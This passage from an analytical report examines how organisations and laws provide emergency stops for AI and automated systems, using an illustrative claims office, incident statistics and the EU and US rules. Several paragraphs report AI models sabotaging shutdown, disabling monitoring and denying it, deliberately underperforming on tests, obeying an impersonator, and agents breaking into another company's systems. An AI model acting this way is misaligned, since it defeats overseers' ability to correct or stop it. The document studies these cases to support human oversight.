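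Sibanda and Sibanda have hospitals agree beforehand how to respond to an alarm, starting with a check that the data are accurate. Perez points out that chemical plants likewise fix their shutdown thresholds in technical standards and operating licences. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to state in advance when they would shut a model down and to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act instead requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it when the organisation has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. Perez objects that this leaves the organisation to judge its own case.

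But a written threshold can be badly wrong. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one type of robot detector to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new runs it gave them in 26.5%. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how to detect when a medical risk model becomes unfair to some groups of patients, tried three alarm thresholds in 48 test runs. None of them caught the change every time, and the middle threshold missed it in eight runs. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but longer delays, and the average delays were understated because they left out runs in which the alarm never sounded. *KAISEN* recommends no standard threshold. An organisation has to choose a false-alarm rate in advance, based on its own costs, set the threshold using data from the people it serves, and set it again when those people change.

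Rules also tend to cover the kind of accident that has already happened. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. The firm fixed the causes of that error but did not ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders. An experienced claims manager may notice something no rule covers, such as three complaints in one morning that use the same odd phrase from a refusal letter.

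A written threshold works best as an upper limit on how long the manager may wait. The manager can stop the automated decisions on judgment alone before the threshold is reached, but once it is passed, anyone who wants to keep waiting has to give a specific reason, such as a storm that has brought in unusually difficult claims. The time limits on the escalation ladder work the same way. The written rule can also include some of the context, such as a lower threshold for the first day after an update.

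### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

The claims office can pay a wrongly refused claimant later, so its average of €200 per error is at least meaningful. Some mistakes, however, are permanent. Suppose the system also approves the demolition of storm-damaged houses and, for illustration, that a wrong demolition costs €300,000 and holding one for a day costs €500. The break-even probability is then one in 600, so a single believable report that the system has mixed up two addresses is enough to justify holding every demolition for the day.

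Another reason to stop early in such cases is that better evidence is useless once the house has been demolished, whereas the office can still demolish it after a day's hold. However, delay can also do permanent harm. If the system schedules emergency roof repairs, halting it before heavy rain may ruin the houses the halt was meant to protect. The rule still applies, but the manager has to count the permanent harm from both stopping and continuing.

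Even if nobody can estimate the probability, the manager may still be able to decide. It is enough to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, and judging that it is "clearly more than 2%" is much easier than giving a number. When reasonable people disagree about whether it is above that point, the next step is to find a narrower or shorter stop whose break-even point everyone agrees the probability exceeds.

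Another approach is to choose the option with the less harmful worst case. In the claims office, the worst result of stopping is a wasted €12,000 and the worst result of continuing is a loss of €55,200, so this approach always favours stopping. If the office stopped after every hour with two errors, it would make about 22 false stops a year, at a cost of €264,000. The case for this approach is stronger when the worst case is a disaster from which nobody could recover. But people could then justify almost any halt by imagining a disaster, so there should be at least some evidence of the danger, and the halt should be as narrow as the danger allows.

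OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is close to this. According to Perez, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, while development continued. "Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of evidence. It is reasonable for a partial pause like this, but it would be hard to defend as a reason to halt a service that millions of people rely on.

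The system itself may also make the evidence unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which AI models disabled their monitoring and denied it, or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. If a system would produce the same clean record whether or not it was safe, that record has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's estimate of its safety.

Another option is to reverse the default, so that the person in charge needs evidence to continue rather than evidence to stop. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. In an ordinary claims system, this would cause many needless halts. It makes more sense when a single failure could be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, provided that whoever renews the authorisation looks at the evidence each time.

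## Who may use the brake, and whether they do

A written threshold is useless unless someone has the authority to act on it and uses that authority. In the illustrative claims office, only the manager may order a full stop, but other organisations let passers-by, ordinary employees or a distant controller do so. The best arrangement depends on who can see the danger and how much harm a needless stop would do.

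### Anyone present

Anybody may press the stop button on an escalator, without training or permission, but people may not think of it.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

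The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. That is encouraging, but two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, since newspapers and television had also covered the death and more people may have been around the second time. Indifference is probably not the main explanation for the first accident. In a study of public conflicts that Perez cites, at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten, and the two riders at Davis did try to help, using their hands instead of the stop button.

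People don't know about such buttons partly because operators fear misuse. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator buttons because it expected pranksters to press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it.

Open access also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a false stop. London's railway rules set penalties for stopping an escalator without an emergency, but somebody first has to find out who did it. Identifying the person is easier in a claims office, because staff log in under their own names. The harder problem there is that the danger is rarely visible, so a clerk who sees one wrong refusal can't tell whether it is an ordinary mistake or the start of a serious fault.

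### An employee recommends and an operator orders

American federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal does not shut the plant down.

California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its refineries must now let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown over a safety hazard, and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A worker who notices a leak therefore has a recognised way to report it, and someone who knows the shutdown sequence carries out any shutdown.

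The arrangement can fail if the worker doesn't want to annoy a supervisor, or if the operator explains the warning away. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure. Staff put it down to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical that escaped and killed four workers. Operators' knowledge of what usually sets off an alarm makes them useful, but it can also lead them to overlook an unusual cause.

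Blame tends to fall on the person who makes the final decision. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. A claims manager could easily become one if twelve clerks recommended a stop by telephone and nobody wrote anything down. The office should record each recommendation and the manager's reason for accepting or rejecting it. The record would protect a manager who had a good reason to refuse and reveal one who ignored a good warning.

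### A signal to someone who decides

A passenger who pulls a train alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. The passenger may have seen smoke that the driver hasn't, but the driver knows whether the train is about to enter a tunnel. This arrangement reduces the harm a prankster can do but doesn't eliminate it. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

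The weakness is that the sender may not know whether anyone has received the signal. After the Holland Park evacuation in 2013, investigators explained how the lack of a visible response spread fear. Fear spread in the same way at Clapham Common station in 2023, when about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out of a train that was partly in a tunnel. Investigators thought the failure to apply the lessons from Holland Park may have contributed.

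Clerks who report a problem and hear nothing back may stop reporting. The claims office should therefore promise to reply within a fixed time, even if only to say that the manager is looking into it.

### Dividing the authority in the claims office

The office could let all 15 of its reviewers halt everything. If each reviewer made one false two-hour stop every two years, there would be 7.5 false stops a year, costing €90,000 at the illustrative €12,000 each. With one serious fault a year, letting all the reviewers halt everything would be worthwhile only if they caught the fault at least 2.7 hours sooner than the manager would.

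The result is very different if each reviewer can hold only one claim type for an hour. A false hold would then cost €300, and 7.5 of them a year would cost €2,250. During a serious fault that affected all types equally, such a hold would save €8,400 an hour, so reviewers would need to act only about 16 minutes sooner to cover that cost. It makes sense to let many people make small, short stops and reserve the large ones for a few.

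This also removes a weak point in California's arrangement. If clerks report eight faults in ten and the manager acts on nine in ten reports, the office stops only 72% of its faults. When the clerk can place the hold first, the manager's hesitation does much less harm because the suspect claims are already paused.

The office needs at least two people who can each order the full stop alone. If each would act nine times in ten and their failures were independent, at least one would act 99% of the time. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 81%. Their failures are unlikely to be independent if they rely on the same report, so the benefit of a second person is smaller than this calculation implies. Even so, either should be able to stop the process, and both should have to agree before it restarts.

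### Whose order the system obeys

Even if an organisation chooses carefully who may use the brake, the system may obey someone else. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had impersonated the owner just by changing a display name to match the owner's.

Agents can also disobey someone who is authorized to stop them. In experiments that Perez cites, some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing orders to the model, made most models more likely to resist. The situations were artificial, and a test with more ordinary ones found resistance in about 16% of cases. Still, a written instruction is too weak to serve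 as a brake.

Both problems are further reasons to keep the brake's controls outside the agent. In the claims office, the separate control that blocks payments and letters should also check the manager's identity, so that the claims system plays no part in validating the order.

### How often people stop harmful AI

The largest study of this question is Perez's own, which uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and used two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the other 1,400. Each model worked from the same summaries and news reports, without access to the other's answers. The models classified whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether the system could have been stopped.

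After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, the study had 1,213 left.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **No stop** | **972** |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal authority to require or perform it | 506 |
| The technology for a stop was missing | 126 |
| **Stop** | **241** |
| A company or other private organisation withdrew the system | 76 |
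| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |

Institutions stopped automated systems far more often than built-in mechanisms did. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its starting to post racist messages. Built-in stops were the least common kind, although people usually imagine a kill switch as something inside the machine.

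The study counted 340 unused stops and 241 stops that did occur, which implies that people failed to use an available stop nearly six times in ten. This is one of the study's least certain results, because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60% of incidents (κ = 0.32, corrected for chance agreement). They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% (κ = 0.46).

Much of the disagreement was about what "available" means. If a company could have switched off its own system but no law required it to, one coder might call that stop available and unused, while another might say that nobody had the authority to demand it. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. When no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, so the 340 is more likely to be too high than too low.

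The figure of 972 is more reliable. Most of the rules for settling disagreements favoured finding a stop, and settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share without a stop was 82.6%. However, Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five, so agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

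The number of missing legal powers depends partly on how incidents were coded. The coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, although the technology to screen them is arguably missing too. The pattern also reverses for physical harm. Among incidents with no available stop, 92% of those with economic harm lacked the legal authority, while 80% of those with physical harm lacked the technology. A claims office is more like the economic harm group, because it can nearly always switch its system off and mainly has to decide who may do so.

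### What a database of failures leaves out

When somebody stops a fault early, there is often no harm to report, so the incident is less likely to enter the database. These findings therefore don't mean that people fail to stop 80% of faulty AI systems.

An example with invented numbers shows how much uneven reporting could distort the database. Suppose 1,000 systems go wrong and people stop 700 of them in time. If reporters hear about 5% of those 700 and half of the other 300, the database will contain 35 cases with a stop and 150 without. It would then show no stop in 81% of cases, although people had stopped 70% of the faulty systems.

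The definition of a stop also raises the figure. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. That rule is sensible for judging whether anyone interrupted the harm, but it means the 972 include accidents that were over before anyone could have reacted.

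Incidents ended in a stop more often when the system was more independent. The rate was 32% for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision and 18% for ordinary tools. People may watch the more independent systems more closely, or their failures may be more alarming. Perez warns that the coders judged a system's independence less reliably than they judged what had stopped it, so this difference needs confirmation.

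### When trained people don't stop

A better test of whether people use a brake is how often they use it when they should. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. The crew should then climb away and try again, which is called a go-around.

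The pilots were at the controls, with the authority and training to abandon the landing and a written rule that required it. Most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can safely continue. The rule may also be stricter than some cases require. Even so, a rule that people ignore 97% of the time gives little protection when an approach is dangerous.

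A claims manager can learn the same habit. If the break-even probability is 18%, a manager who ignores the alarm will usually turn out to be right, and may come to think the threshold is overcautious. The office should therefore judge the manager by whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, even if it turned out well.

### How attention and skill fade

People tend to accept suggestions from the automated systems they work with, even when the suggestions are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. For someone holding a brake, a screen of normal readings amounts to a suggestion that nothing is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents also wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

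Some people make the opposite error: they distrust algorithms and overrule them when they are right. Perez mentions this alongside automation bias. A manager like this would order too many false stops, so simply telling people to be more suspicious is a poor remedy.

Attention fades for a different reason, which is that people watching the process rarely have to step in. They gradually lose track of what it is doing, and may then need several minutes to understand a situation that someone doing the work would have recognised immediately. This differs from the tiredness of a reviewer who has read too many claims, because the person watching may have done nothing all day.

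People lose skills they don't practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. New staff may be worse off than experienced ones, since they might never learn to decide a claim without the system. But experience is only a partial defence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who trusted an AI agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

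A decline in reviewers' skill would cost the claims office money during a fault, though nothing on an ordinary day would reveal the decline. The cumulative test from the random sample takes about 2.5 hours to detect a serious fault if reviewers recognise every error they read, and about 7.6 hours if they notice only half. At the illustrative figures, the extra five hours or so would cost about €170,000.

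How far the research applies to AI agents is less certain. A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues connects decades of work on older kinds of automation to newer and thinner evidence about AI. The newer evidence includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. We can infer little from that finding about running a claims office. The older research on fading vigilance is a firmer basis for planning.

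### Remedies, and how well they work

There are many proposals for keeping people ready to intervene, but few of them have evidence from actual stops.

| Remedy | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Make the brake visible and remind people to use it | At Davis station, the second response took about two minutes instead of more than twenty | Only two accidents, with much news coverage in between |
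| Give warnings that are hard to ignore | Aviation adopted them in response to the low go-around rate | Too many false warnings could teach people to ignore these too |
| Form a view before seeing the system's answer | Experiments that Green cites found that people then worked better with an algorithm | The experiments concerned single decisions, not halts |
| Rotate staff and teach them to recognise fatigue | Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, drawing on earlier research | They offer an argument for these measures, not a trial of them |
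| Have people regularly do the work by hand | It follows from the research on lost skill | Nobody knows how much practice is enough |
| Hold drills | They show how often the brake works under test | People may behave differently when a stop has real costs |
| Protect people who speak up | California and Connecticut forbid large AI developers to punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks | The laws protect the report, not the decision to stop |

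Drills and manual practice seem the best options for the claims office. Neither has the strongest published support, but the office can check whether they are working. It can see how often the manager responds to a drill, and can compare clerks' manual decisions with the correct ones. It can't easily learn whether a poster or a training course has worked until there is a real fault.

Manual practice can also require little extra work. If reviewers decide the cases in the random sample before seeing the system's answers, they maintain their skill and improve the estimate of the error rate, though this takes longer than checking an answer.

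Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to build in deliberate friction, points where a person has to stop and think. For example, a manager could have to estimate the previous day's error rate each morning before seeing it. This would take a minute, and a manager whose estimates were often far off would have a reason to look more closely. If there were too many of these prompts, people would just click through them.

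A machine that halts itself and then alerts a person avoids some of these weaknesses. Perez notes that certified flight-control systems can already take over from the crew in some conditions. But the person alerted must still decide what to do next, and will decide badly after years without practice.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with stopping a system in two main places. The first, Article 14(4)(e), contains the safe-state requirement and applies to providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems. They must give the people who oversee a system a "stop" button or something similar. The current text from the European Commission qualifies all such measures with "as appropriate and proportionate".

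Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend the system when it may present a risk, even if staff have followed the instructions. The deployer must also monitor the system and report the risk to the provider or distributor and to the public authority that supervises the market.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them both. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

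The articles leave organisations to decide which employee may order a halt, how much evidence that person needs, and what happens to somebody who orders one too late or without good reason. The Act is more specific about who must approve some decisions beforehand. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for the brake.

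A deployer that has to judge its own case may also know little about the system, because the provider writes the instructions and runs the tests. A welfare agency that buys a benefits system might notice a rise in complaints but be unable to tell whether the software is causing them. Perez would give deployers access to the provider's test procedures. When a deployer presents credible evidence that a stop may be necessary, Perez would also require the public authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision within a set time.

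Under the Act, public authorities can order a company to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, which can include disabling its use. But no authority may press the stop button that Article 14 requires, and nobody has to confirm that a suspended system has stopped running. Companies ordinarily have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 after a death. That may be fast enough for an investigation, but a claims system with a serious fault would make 1,680 extra wrong decisions in one ten-hour day.

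### Stopping rules elsewhere

The EU's rules are limited, but most others are even more limited. Of the forty documents Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and one Californian law. Perez counted any requirement that lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or makes a company build in the means to do so.

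Seven in forty somewhat exaggerates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company policies, which would seldom impose a legal duty. Counting the chatbot laws as one would make it seven in 28. The content of the seven is a greater concern, because only the EU's Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws deal with halting a system in operation. California's law, one of the other four, makes a company revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but everyone else can go on using the system.

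Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency has the job of preparing for one. Vietnam's law assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, the companies must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also require a suspension.

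### The American AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

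The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. The government would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities.

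The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt or a lesser measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes sabotage of a shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

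A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Unlike the EU's Act, the bill would make the company confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would then have to check.

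The main weakness is that the Secretary has to wait for an incident. Some of the listed incidents are warning signs, such as a system hiding an ability from its monitors, so the government would not always have to wait for deaths. But the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that drew the most attention to it.

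The bill would not cover the claims office, which is far too small, but it might cover the company that supplies the office's AI model. An order against that company could halt the office's decisions even though no one in the office chose to stop. The bill would require the supplier to notify its users as far as practicable, but the notice might come after the model had stopped working. The office should therefore also plan for a stop that it did not order and cannot lift, and its staff should know which claims to decide by hand first.
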